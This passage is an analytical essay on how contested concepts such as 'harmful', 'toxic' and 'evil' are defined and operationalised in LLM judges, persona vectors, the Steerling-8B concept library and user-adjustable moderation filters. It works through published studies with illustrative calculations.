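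The researchers then gave the judge models instructions for interpreting the rules, based on how American courts read statutes. One instruction was to read the text narrowly, another was to read it broadly in light of its purpose, and ten others were adapted from more specific legal conventions. Without instructions, all five models tended on average towards broad readings. But most favoured narrow readings of two rules that mention harm explicitly, one against "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm" and one against being harmful or offensive to non-Western traditions. For a rule on minimising existential risks, the broad reading dominated entirely. Because a judge's leaning varies by rule, a developer can't correct for it with a single adjustment.

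To measure disagreement, He and colleagues used *entropy*. If a share p of the judges says that a reply complies, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. A 4–1 split gives 0.72. They tested the instructions on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. For each of these rules, giving no instruction produced the highest or nearly the highest entropy. The rule about not making assumptions about the user benefited from many of the instructions, and the one about humanity's benefit from only a few. Some improvement was likely in any case, because the researchers had picked these rules for their high disagreement without instructions.

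A longer document doesn't remove the problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three judges OpenAI's complete public Model Spec. The judges assessed 5,000 replies by OpenAI's models to questions designed to make legitimate values conflict. They could label each reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the researchers counted the last two as flagged.

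| Judge model | Replies flagged |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.1% |
| o3 | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% |

All three models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Agreement among the three was moderate (kappa = 0.42). Claude flagged the most replies, but differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement. The other two judges flagged almost the same number of replies but disagreed on 23% of the replies. If they had ranked the replies in the same order and differed only in threshold, they would have disagreed on about 1%.

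The judges' written reasons suggest what they disagreed about. A parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. The o3 judge passed the reply because it contained nothing false. Claude flagged it because leaving out two well-established theories violated the specification's requirement for factual accuracy. In another case, a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works. Claude passed a simplified, educational answer, while o3 flagged it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer.

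In a third case, a user asked the OpenAI model to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini accepted the refusal because the specification lets a model push back on requests that go against the user's interests. Claude flagged it because the specification also allows users to have their own material transformed. No judge was consistently stricter than the others. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the specification rather than oversights.

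The measured rate of violations also depends heavily on how a developer combines the judges' verdicts. Zhang and colleagues took the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most from one another and counted those in which all five models' replies broke the specification. The share was 9.7% by a majority vote of the judges and 49.4% when a flag from any one judge was enough.

### Separating noise from a different reading

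Two model judges may disagree because they interpret a rule differently, or because one of them would have given a different verdict on another run. Persuasive explanations don't show which cause is responsible, since a model can write an equally persuasive case for the opposite verdict next time. Asking the same model the same question again is a better test.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, June 2026) compared how often six models agreed with each other and with themselves when applying short principles. Language models had extracted these principles from records of which of two replies people preferred. Given a principle and a pair of replies, a model voted for one reply or marked the principle as not applicable. When two different models both voted, they chose the same reply 72.2% of the time. A single model repeating the task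 agreed with itself 80.5% of the time.

The correction for slips by toxicity raters also works here. Let n be the rate at which a model contradicts itself, D the rate at which two models disagree, and d the share of cases on which their settled answers differ. If models depart from their settled answers at random, then

d = (D − n) / (1 − 2n)

With D = 0.278 and n = 0.195, d is about 0.14. On these assumptions, the two models' interpretations of the principle really differ in about one case in seven, and most of their observed disagreement is noise.

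Agreement also varied widely between pairs of models. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed on 79.9% of votes, almost as often as a typical model agreed with itself. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, agreed on only 65% to 67%. Some apparent differences in how models read a principle may therefore come from a small model's failure to follow it. Most of the example principles concern style and detail, such as whether a reply gives concrete examples, so agreement on principles with words like "harmful" could be higher or lower.

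The same calculation suggests that some of the disagreement over the Model Spec could come from models' inconsistency rather than different readings of it. If Gemini and o3 were as inconsistent as Clifford and colleagues' models, their usual verdicts would differ on only about 6% of replies. For Claude and o3, which disagreed on 32%, the figure would be about 21%. Stronger models that reason at length may well be more consistent than that, in which case different readings would explain more of the disagreement.

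Clifford and colleagues found another way that a written list of principles can leave the verdict open. They combined separate votes for each principle by simple majority, and also gave a model the whole list and let it decide. The two methods chose the same reply only 73.4% of the time, because a list of principles doesn't rank them for cases where they conflict. A rubric with items for "harmful", "honest" and "helpful" has the same problem unless its author supplies the weights.

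### Criteria with more than one correct rating

To check a judge model against people, evaluators collect several human ratings for each reply, treat the majority rating as correct, and choose the judge that matches it most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong when a careful rater could defend more than one answer, and calls such a rating task *indeterminate*.

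The first problem is the form of the question. In a *forced-choice* task, the rater must pick one answer, while in a *response-set* task she selects every answer she considers reasonable, which can include both "harmful" and "not harmful". Many people might select both for the reply about driving after three pints. If they have to choose, some will give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt and answer "not harmful", others will answer "harmful" to be cautious, and a judge model will have its own tendency.

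Suppose ten raters assess 100 replies. They all agree that 60 are harmless and 20 are harmful. For each of the other 20, six raters think "harmful" and "not harmful" are both reasonable answers, and four accept only "not harmful". If raters must choose one answer and the six give the reply the benefit of the doubt, all ten vote "not harmful", and the votes can't distinguish these disputed replies from the 60 harmless ones.

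Two judge models both get the clear cases right. Judge A treats the disputed replies as simply not harmful. Judge B, like most of the raters, treats either answer as reasonable, but labels the replies "harmful" when it has to choose. The deployer wants to block any reply that at least half of people would accept as harmful, which includes the disputed 20.

| | Matches the raters' forced choices | Matches the raters on whether "harmful" is a reasonable answer |
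|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Judge B | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The usual check selects Judge A, which would let through all 20 disputed replies. Judge B interprets these cases as the raters do and loses only because it breaks ties the other way. Guerdan and colleagues prove that we can't in general work out from forced choices which sets of answers raters would have accepted, even if the raters never make mistakes. One remedy is to add a third option such as "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three without it.

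In most of these simulations, rater errors did less damage than the forced choice itself. An error in the human ratings affects the comparison with every judge, so it often leaves the judges' ranking unchanged. Forced choice can change the ranking because each judge breaks ties in its own way.

Guerdan and colleagues then tested five commercial models on Civil Comments, a public dataset of reader comments rated for toxicity. The dataset contains only forced choices, so they had to assume how often a rater who hadn't chosen "toxic" would still have accepted it as reasonable. At assumed rates of 0 to 20%, the standard check picked the best judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5. At 30% it still picked Claude, but Claude's decisions about which comments to block matched the raters' on only 55% of items, against 84% for Mistral Small, a relative loss of 34.5%.

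The reversal therefore shows only what could happen, since nobody asked these raters which answers they would have accepted. The researchers defend 30% as plausible because the two models that best matched the human ratings had rates of 32% and 44%. This is weak support, because the problem arises when people and models resolve ambiguity differently. But even a small rate matters for other purposes, since raising it from 0 to 5% doubled the estimated share of toxic comments.

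Asking for every reasonable answer shows how many people would accept each verdict, but the deployer still has to decide how many are enough. That depends on how cautious the deployer wants to be. Someone running a forum for crime writers, for example, might block only replies that nearly everyone considers harmful, and Judge A does better under that rule.

### Whether a written policy settles its own meaning

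OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard with downloadable weights in October 2025. It is one of the newer classifiers that read the deployer's own policy. It reasons about how the policy applies to a piece of content and returns a verdict. A deployer who dislikes the verdict can read the reasoning, edit the policy and try again without retraining the model.

Such a policy can settle which of the four questions the classifier should answer. A deployer might write "Flag replies that make physical injury more likely, and ignore offence." A crude joke would pass, and the estimate about the three pints would probably be flagged. But the policy doesn't specify what to compare the reply with. The estimate may have made an accident more likely than a refusal would have, but less likely than no answer would have if the man would then have had a fourth pint. The policy also doesn't specify how large an increase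 in risk is enough to flag a reply.

The people who wrote a policy and the people it protects may also want different things from it. Rastogi and colleagues compared DIVE's crowd with the policy-trained raters and with two automatic safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The trained raters judged 24% of the images unsafe, ShieldGemma 25% and LlavaGuard 34%. All three passed many of the biased images that the crowd considered harmful, and the researchers call these misses false negatives. The term is correct if the crowd's judgement defines harm. But a trained rater who passes an image that many people find insulting may have applied the guidelines perfectly, and any fault would then lie in the guidelines.

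He and colleagues tested whether rewording a rule makes its meaning clearer. A small model proposed new versions of five rules, and a larger one judged conversations under each version 12 times, once for each legal interpretive strategy. The researchers looked for wordings that made the 12 verdicts agree. The table shows the average entropy of the verdicts on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

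| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" | not contain content that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
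| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

An 11–1 split among the 12 readings on every conversation would give an entropy of 0.413, so even the worst original rule caused only modest disagreement in this test. Almost no disagreement remained after the rewriting.

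The first three revisions each turn a duty into a ban, which may be how they achieved this. A recipe for bread neither discourages torture nor promotes it, so a strict reader could fail it under the original rule but not under the revised one. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture, and the judge can now pass them easily. But a neutral description of medieval torture breaks the original rule on a natural reading and satisfies the new one. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each revision in the table most of them saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method can alter a rule's meaning and doesn't guarantee that the new version matches what its author intended.

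The 12 readings also all came from one model with different instructions. Clifford and colleagues' results suggest that clearer wording improves agreement between different models much less. They discarded weak principles and rewrote others using examples where these had failed. Different models then voted alike 73.0% of the time, compared with 72.2% before, and agreed slightly less often about whether a principle applied. The rewriting did help with combining the principles, since the majority vote across separate principles now matched the verdict of a model given the whole list 78.4% of the time.

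Neither team tested gpt-oss-safeguard, but it does the same job as their judge models, so a deployer has reason to check how it applies a new policy. Using it to classify a set of difficult replies several times under the policy shows how much of the variation is noise. Doing the same with a second model shows where each model is consistent but the two disagree, and the policy needs another sentence or a worked example for those cases. The deployer would have to repeat the check after upgrading the classifier, because the operational definition depends on the model as well as the policy text.

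## Value-laden controls inside language models

Developers can steer a language model along an internal direction named after a concept, such as "evil" or "sycophancy". The examples or labels used to produce the direction define the concept, but the user sees only the name on the control. This makes the definition harder to examine and object to than the wording of a written policy. This section describes how two systems turn definitions into controls. One finds a direction for a single trait in a model that has already been trained, and the other trains a model from the start on tens of thousands of named concepts.

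### The persona vector for "evil"

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 to monitor and control character traits in language models. Their pipeline starts with a trait's name and description. As Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, summarise it, the pipeline automatically turns the description into contrasting responses and filters them. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, applied the method to two open models and reproduced the prompts, so it is possible to follow the definition of "evil" through each step:

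1. The description becomes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions to the model. One prompt in each pair tells the model to display the trait, and the other tells it to do the opposite.
2. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 responses.
3. The researchers average the model's activations h at one layer over each response, and subtract one group's mean from the other's:

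v = mean(h under "evil" prompts) − mean(h under opposite prompts)

4. A judge model reads responses with a rubric based on the description and scores the trait from 0 to 100.

To monitor a model, a developer computes the dot product of v with the model's activation h and treats a higher value as more "evil". To steer the model, the developer replaces h with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

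The description requires a deliberate effort to hurt or manipulate people, motivated by "malice and hatred". It adds that evil entities take satisfaction in human pain. This describes a film villain well, but it leaves out many things that people call evil:

- A manufacturer keeps selling a cot that it knows can suffocate babies, because a recall would cost more than the lawsuits.
- An official schedules trains to a death camp as carefully as any other trains, hoping for promotion.
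- A revolutionary has thousands of people killed in the sincere belief that humanity will benefit.
- A man tortures dogs for fun.

The first two are cases of callous indifference. Elstein and Hurka's repaired definition of "cruel" covers both people who are indifferent to a victim's pain and people who want it, but this description of "evil" covers only people who want it. It also misses the revolutionary, who lacks the malice, and the man who tortures dogs, who doesn't harm humans. A narrow definition may have been a sensible choice for research, since a model can easily act out an extreme character. It becomes a problem if someone relies on a low "evil" score as a sign that a model is safe, because a model with a low score could still calmly advise the manufacturer not to recall the cot.

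The definition of "evil" also changes between the description, the prompts and the judge's rubric. The description includes taking pleasure in pain, but only one of the five "evil" prompts includes it, and the rubric lists it as something an evil response *may* express. Izawa and colleagues call the opposite prompts neutral, yet these instruct the model to be kind, honest and compassionate. The vector therefore points away from kindness as well as towards malice. An indifferent answer might lie partway along it, even though the description excludes indifference. A developer could test this by comparing the scores of callous, malicious and ordinary advice.

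A direction can also fail to capture a definition that requires several features at once. Suppose the dot product with v adds one point each for harm, hatred and delight in pain. A harmless joke in which a pantomime villain cackles about his hatred would score 2, and the advice about the cot would score 1. Neither has all three features, but the joke ranks higher. This problem doesn't arise if the model has a single internal feature for the whole combination and v is the direction for that feature.

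Izawa and colleagues' main finding is that, in each model, they could control the traits they studied by steering only three attention heads, which are small components that move information between words. They call these "style modulation heads" because the heads mainly affect style, with little effect on factual content or following instructions. The "evil" vector may therefore partly capture how villains talk. If so, a model that gave dangerous help in a friendly tone could score low on it, although Izawa and colleagues did not test this.

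The same method can produce a control based on an insult. Izawa and colleagues added a trait called "loser" and used GPT-5 to help write its prompts. One prompt is an instruction to blame bad luck or "unfair systems" for outcomes, and its counterpart is an instruction to emphasise personal agency. A user who turned "loser" down to get more cheerful advice might also make the model less likely to attribute poverty to injustice.

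### How well the "evil" scores match human judgement

Izawa and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, against three human annotators. Each annotator saw pairs of responses and chose the one in each pair that showed more of a trait. Their choices matched the judge's ranking 92.8% of the time across six traits, with the lowest agreement, 86.7%, for "evil".

These figures come from only ten pairs per trait, so the result for "evil" is 26 matching answers out of 30. The pairs were also easy by design, since each contained one coherent response with a trait score above 80 and another with a score between 10 and 30. The annotators could usually tell the judge's clear cases of evil from responses with little of it, which is a useful minimum. The check left out the middle of the scale, where people who disagree about indifference would be most likely to disagree with the judge. Because the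 annotators only compared responses, the check also can't establish whether they would call either one evil.

### How Steerling-8B got its labels

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Like a concept bottleneck model, it passes its predictions through a layer of named concepts. The score of each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts, a larger set of unnamed ones and a remainder. Each concept's direction is one of the model's parameters, so nobody has to estimate it after training, which avoids a weakness of persona vectors. But the model can learn named concepts only if someone first labels its training text.

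The developers produced most of the labels in five steps:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open language model, gave each passage about 10 to 15 tags for things like its topic, purpose and tone. This produced some 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. Mistral scored how coherent each group was, and the developers discarded about 17,000.
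3. Mistral read 50 to 100 tags from each remaining group and wrote a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description.
4. The developers merged near-duplicates, with a language model writing a new name for each merged group. About 33,606 concepts remained.
5. They trained a smaller model on 2.3 million of the labelled passages and used it to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

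Of the 33,732 labels in the full library, 126 come from lists that the developers fixed in advance: about 80 tones, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 categories relevant to alignment. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* gives "analytical" and "clinical" as examples of tones. The definitions of the eight alignment categories matter most to an overseer, but where Madsen and colleagues' paper introduces the lists, it gives only the number of these categories. A language model assigned the labels by choosing the categories *relevant* to each passage.

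Relevance is a poor test for a value-laden concept. An insult is relevant to toxicity, but so is a historian's essay on insults. The rubric for checking the library's labels is similarly ambiguous because a passage can get the top score for a concept by either strongly exhibiting it or explicitly discussing it. An essay against racism could therefore score 5 out of 5 for "racism". An overseer who sees "racism" listed among the reasons for an output can't tell from the name whether the model was expressing racism or writing about it.

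A missing label is also hard to interpret. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) states that the labels are positive only, so a passage without the label "politeness" counts as unknown, not impolite. Yet the training formula compares the model's estimate with 0 wherever a label is missing. Steerling can therefore learn that a concept is absent from a passage because the labelling model overlooked it or had reached its limit on labels per passage.

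Mistral also did much of the checking. It rated how strongly each concept was present in a passage, from 1 to 5, and the developers counted 2 or more as a success. The rubric describes a 2 as a minimal connection or a surface-level mention. This threshold is reasonable for collecting passages about marine life, but for "manipulative" it would accept passages that have little to do with manipulation. On passages held out from training, the smaller model's labels averaged 2.94, just under "moderately present". People who rated small samples of the earlier tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, so Mistral was not unusually lenient.

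For another measure, Mistral judged whether the words that a concept makes more likely fit the concept's name. The prompt describes the name as "human-assigned", although a language model wrote nearly all the names. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) again used a Mistral model to judge 2,000 steered outputs covering 100 concepts. The average concept score rose from 0.015 without steering to 0.783 with it, and text quality fell by 16%. This is good evidence that the controls change what the model writes about. But if Mistral classifies manipulation in an unusual way, that could affect the tags, the names and the test results alike, and more testing with Mistral would not reveal it.

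### What people agreed on in the naming study

Madsen and colleagues recognised that a language model can write a fluent name for a meaningless group of tags, and that another language model may then approve it. They therefore ran a study with people. For each concept c, they listed the words w with the highest *lift*:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "lease" appears in 5% of passages with a certain concept but in 0.05% of all passages, its lift for that concept is 100.

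In the first phase, nine annotators saw the word lists for 100 concepts without the concepts' names. They suggested names and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Across 303 responses, they judged the concept recognisable in 55%, borderline in 27%, and the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In the second phase, which covered 34 concepts, eight annotators rated how well several names fitted each word list, without knowing who or what had written the names.

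| Name shown to annotators | Mean fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The library's name, written by a language model | 3.98 |
| A name written by another annotator | 3.50 |
| The name of a different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| The name of a different concept in the same subject area | 2.08 |
| A deliberately vague name | 1.62 |

People clearly preferred the library's names to those of neighbouring concepts, so the names are not arbitrary. Their lead over human names is harder to interpret, because the annotators named the concepts from the word lists alone, whereas Mistral had seen the tags behind each concept.

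The study doesn't show that people agree about where a concept applies, because the annotators never judged whether a concept was present in a passage. Nearly everyone would accept "manipulation" as the name for a list containing "guilt", "coerce", "deceive" and "exploit". But if people who rated that name 5 out of 5 read a charity's letter that opens with a photograph of a starving child, some would call it manipulative and others would call it an honest appeal.

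The study was also unlikely to include the most contested labels, the eight alignment categories. It did not select for them, and a simple random sample of 100 concepts from the library would have about a 2% chance of containing any. The true chance is different because the researchers drew ten concepts from each of nine large subject areas and ten from the rest. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the study validates their way of naming concepts and not every concept, and that particular uses may need their own audits.

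For many concepts, a user needs little more than a recognisable name. Steerling also learned about 100,000 concepts without labels. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes some of these, including British spelling and broken Unicode characters. Anyone can check such a name against examples, and few people will dispute the result.

A control whose name sounds purely technical can also affect values. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) demonstrate a chatbot built on Steerling that describes a computer scientist in male terms. When they suppress a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description becomes gender neutral. An auditor who looked only for controls with names like "bias" or "gender" would miss this one.

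### Whether a direction can match a human definition of harm

A developer can look for a harmfulness direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones, much as Chen and colleagues did for "evil". Whether that direction can match what people mean by "harmful" depends partly on which of the word's four senses they have in mind.

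No direction in a model's activations can fully capture harm in the sense of an actual setback to someone. When a chatbot tells a man that he can probably drive after three pints, its activations are the same whether he gets home safely or crashes. A fixed direction also can't reliably track breaches of a policy, because the developer may change the policy. It is more likely to track risk and offence, because people also have to judge these from the text and what they know about its readers.

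Even for one of these senses, a direction v gives only one ranking. If v · h is higher for a crude joke than for a polite insult, the ranking matches the views of people who find the joke more offensive, but not of those who find the insult worse. A developer could fit separate directions for different groups of people, as Göpfert and colleagues did for film tags. Each might then match one group's definition, but a single control called "harmfulness" could not match them all.

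Some good evidence suggests that language models have usable directions for value-laden concepts. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) extracts directions for hundreds of concepts and finds that they transfer well between human languages, can help detect toxic content, and are more effective at steering newer and larger models. A direction that works in several languages must represent more than particular English words. Models have also learned from a great deal of text in which people call things harmful, so something inside them probably resembles ordinary usage.

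Transfer between languages may mean only that the model applies one standard to all of them, so it doesn't show that their speakers share that standard. In Lee and colleagues' study, the five national panels were unanimous on little more than half of the posts. On each of the other posts, a direction that gave the same result for every country would conflict with at least one panel's judgment.

Transfer may also depend on how the concept got its name. In Karne's study, the labels that transferred poorly to Serbian came from a language model naming existing features. A researcher who extracts a direction for a chosen concept instead starts from examples of it. This gives people more control over what the name covers, but it makes their choice of examples more important.

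Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) report that seemingly unsteerable concepts can become completely steerable after subtle changes in how researchers extract them. Failing to find a concept in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. But if small changes in method produce different directions for the same concept, whoever extracts the direction for "harmful" also helps decide what "harmful" means in the resulting control.

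Developers often test a direction by steering with it and checking whether behaviour changes as its name suggests. Kelkar and colleagues' study of sycophancy shows that a direction can pass this test without being the model's only direction for the named concept. They built one vector from about 2,000 questions with answers labelled sycophantic or honest, and compared it with existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. Nobody had made the role vectors with sycophancy in mind, though the researchers did tune how strongly to apply them. On average, these three role vectors reduced sycophancy by 68% as much as the purpose-built vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B, even though they were nearly perpendicular to it, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value.

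The role names also did not reliably indicate what the vectors would do. Steering towards roles such as Peacekeeper did not consistently make the models more sycophantic. To reduce sycophancy with the Scientist vector, the researchers had to steer towards it in Gemma and away from it in Qwen. In Qwen, even random vectors of the same size reduced sycophancy on average, so some of the 98% may come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. Kelkar and colleagues did not study harmfulness, but the same doubts would apply if the test were used for it.

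These doubts apply to a result for Steerling. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that controlling concepts cut the share of prompts that produced harmful responses from 80% to 29%. The prompts covered weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. Guide Labs suppressed the concepts that were active in a harmful output and also copied the pattern of concepts behind the reply "I cannot help with that". The second method can work without any concept of harm, because it pushes the model to refuse whatever the request is. The reduction is useful for a developer who wants fewer dangerous answers, but it doesn't show that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as people do. To test that, Guide Labs could apply the same controls to innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

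Researchers could test the direction's definition of harm directly, without steering, by choosing one sense of harm, collecting ratings from several groups of people, and comparing each group's ranking of the cases with the direction's. The cases should include harmful advice given calmly and crude but harmless jokes, so that a direction that tracked only tone would do badly. If the direction predicted a group's average ratings as well as a typical member of that group did, researchers could reasonably say that it matched the group's definition. How closely it matched the other groups' ratings would show how far the same control could serve them.

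## What users change when they intervene on a contested concept

A user who disagrees with a model's score for a named concept can often change it, and the system records the change the same way whatever her reason. If she switches "toxic" from "no" to "yes" for a comment, the system logs the comment, the concept, and the old and new values. She may have been pointing out something the model missed, applying her own idea of toxicity, or just trying to get the comment hidden.

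### Three acts behind one edit

A small model shows why her reason matters. Imagine a forum that estimates the chance y that a comment will draw a complaint, and hides the comment if the estimate reaches 0.5. The estimate depends on two concepts. The value t is 1 if the comment is toxic, which the operator defines as insulting a person, and r is 1 if the comment replies to someone:

y = 0.05 + 0.50t + 0.20r

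The developer fitted these weights to past comments labelled under the operator's definition, so 0.50 is the amount by which an insult raises the chance of a complaint. In one example, the model scores three replies as not toxic and gives each an estimate of 0.25. When a user sets t to 1 for all three, each estimate rises to 0.75.

| Reply | Why she sets "toxic" to 1 | Estimate after the edit | Share of such replies that draw complaints |
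|---|---|---|---|
| An insult spelled with asterisks | The model missed the insult | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A condescending remark with no insult | She counts condescension as toxic | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Praise for a rival team | She wants it gone | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Her change to the label on the disguised insult is a *correction*. The new value is right under the operator's definition, so the formula gives the right estimate. Her change to the label on the condescending remark is a *substitution*, because she replaces the operator's definition with her own. Condescension raises the chance of a complaint by only 0.10, but the formula adds the 0.50 that belongs to insults, so an estimate that was 0.10 too low becomes 0.40 too high. Her change to the label on the praise for a rival team is *forcing* an outcome. She doesn't think the reply is toxic in any sense, but she has noticed that this switch hides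 replies.

Concept bottleneck models are meant to let a person who knows more than the model about a concept improve the output by changing the concept's value. Only the correction works this way. A substitution, in which the user applies her own definition of the concept, can improve an estimate by luck, for instance if she also counts veiled threats as toxic and these draw as many complaints as insults do. She could not tell from the screen whether this had happened.

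The weights matter less in a personal filter that hides whatever counts as toxic and predicts nothing else. If a user wants to hide one post, substitution and forcing both work. Problems arise only when she wants the filter to treat future posts the same way.

When researchers discuss users intervening on a concept, they usually mean correcting it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes artificial benchmarks for concept models, describes a user correcting a wrongly detected concept. But some experiments called human intervention are closer to forcing the right answer. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a system that classifies an image from a caption. The researchers took images from the 20 classes that the system most often got wrong and added the correct class's top-ranked concept to each caption. On a dataset of flowers, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8%. This shows that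 the classifier responds to concepts, but a user who doesn't already know the correct class could not choose edits this way.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had people edit concepts, then tried to classify the edits. Twelve people with dermatology expertise diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, and 104 others, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model's advice. Some participants could adjust each concept with a slider. The researchers called an edit "error correction" if the participant changed that concept only once for the item and moved it to within 0.1 of either end of the scale. They called all other edits "feature adjustment".

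By this rule, 48 of the dermatology experts' 93 edits were error corrections. The rule helps to separate decisive edits from experiments, in which participants put the value back close to where it had been. They did this in 11 of those 93 edits and in 60 of the blackjack players' 243. But someone who substitutes a definition or forces an outcome also tends to move the slider once, all the way. This hardly matters in blackjack, where everyone defines an ace the same way. With "toxic", the rule could count substituted definitions and forced outcomes as error corrections too.

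Participants' edits often made the concept values more accurate, but they mostly did not improve the model's answers as the method is meant to. Furby and colleagues conclude that participants were often adjusting concepts that had little weight in the model.

### From the log to the next model

Edits look like free training labels, and a developer may want to use them. Suppose users of the forum switch 100 comments to "toxic", and that 50 of these edits are corrections, 30 are substitutions for condescension and 20 are forced. A detector retrained on the log will learn that "toxic" covers insults, some condescension and some praise for rival teams. If the developer also refits the output weight to these comments, it will come out near the average effect of the mixture:

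0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.28

Before the update, an insult that wasn't a reply got an estimate of 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55, which was enough to hide it. It now gets 0.33 and stays up. A condescending reply now gets 0.53 and is hidden for everyone. The users who wanted a stricter forum have therefore caused more insults to stay up. A developer who mixed the log with the original labels would see a smaller shift in the same direction. If all 100 edits had been corrections, the weight would have stayed at 0.50.

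The log also gives most weight to the people who edit most. In Furby and colleagues' studies, only 7 of the 12 dermatology experts and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had the option made any edits. A comment's score may go unedited because everyone accepts it or because nobody checked it.

### When a filter follows someone else's definition

Editing posts one at a time is slow, so services offer settings that apply to all of them. Suppose the operator's definition marks 200 of 1,000 posts as toxic and the user's marks 150, with 100 posts marked by both.

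| | User would hide | User would keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator marks toxic | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Operator does not | 50 | 750 | 800 |

When fully on, the filter hides 100 posts that she would have kept, which is half of all the posts it hides, and shows 50 that she would have hidden. The definitions agree on 85% of the posts, but kappa is only 0.48.

Many filters score every post, hide those above a cut-off, and let users move the cut-off with a slider. The slider doesn't change the order of the posts. She and the operator differ in more than threshold, because 50 of her 150 posts are outside the operator's 200. If they differed only in threshold, her 150 would be the posts that the operator's system scores highest, and a slider set at that point would suit her perfectly.

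To see how the slider can help her, we assume the 100 shared posts are spread evenly through the operator's top 200, and her other 50 evenly through the remaining 800.

| Posts the slider hides | Hidden, but she would keep them | Visible, but she would hide them | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 600 | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 850 | 0 | 850 |

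A slider can correct a difference in threshold, but not a difference in sense. Up to 200 posts, moving the slider only trades one kind of mistake for the other. Past 200, it hides 15 posts she would keep for each one she wants hidden. If the shared posts happened to be the operator's top 100, setting the slider at 100 would leave only 50 mistakes, but no setting could leave fewer.

Separate sliders for separate categories give a user more control, provided that the operator's categories match the distinctions she wants to make. Two sliders solve her problem if she minds insults but not swearing. But if she disputes what counts as an insult, the "insults" slider has the same fault as a single slider, because it still applies the operator's definition.

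### What people make of these controls

Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, interviewed 24 social media users for about 80 minutes each. Participants tried four controls on a mock feed of 30 comments: an on-off switch for toxicity, a word filter, and two five-level sliders. One slider set how toxic a comment had to be before it disappeared, and the other set how much of the toxic material to remove. Participants also looked at screenshots of Bleep, Intel's tool for voice chat in games, which has separate sliders for categories such as "aggression" and "misogyny".

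Participants found the word filter easy to understand but too rigid. An Australian pointed out that a word many people find obscene is usually harmless where he lives. With the sliders, participants wanted to know what "toxic" covered and how one level differed from the next. One man compared two comments that both contained insults and couldn't see why the system treated one as worse. Moving the slider wouldn't have helped, because he objected to how the system ranked the comments. Another participant objected to misogyny but not to name-calling, and asked how Intel's sliders would handle a post that contained both.

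One woman had received rape threats and wanted threatening posts to stay visible, because they could warn her of danger offline. She accepted the label "toxic" but didn't think it should make a post disappear. A company that treated her settings as her definition of toxicity would conclude that she thought threats were harmless. But two participants saw their settings as training data, and thought platforms should pay users for it.

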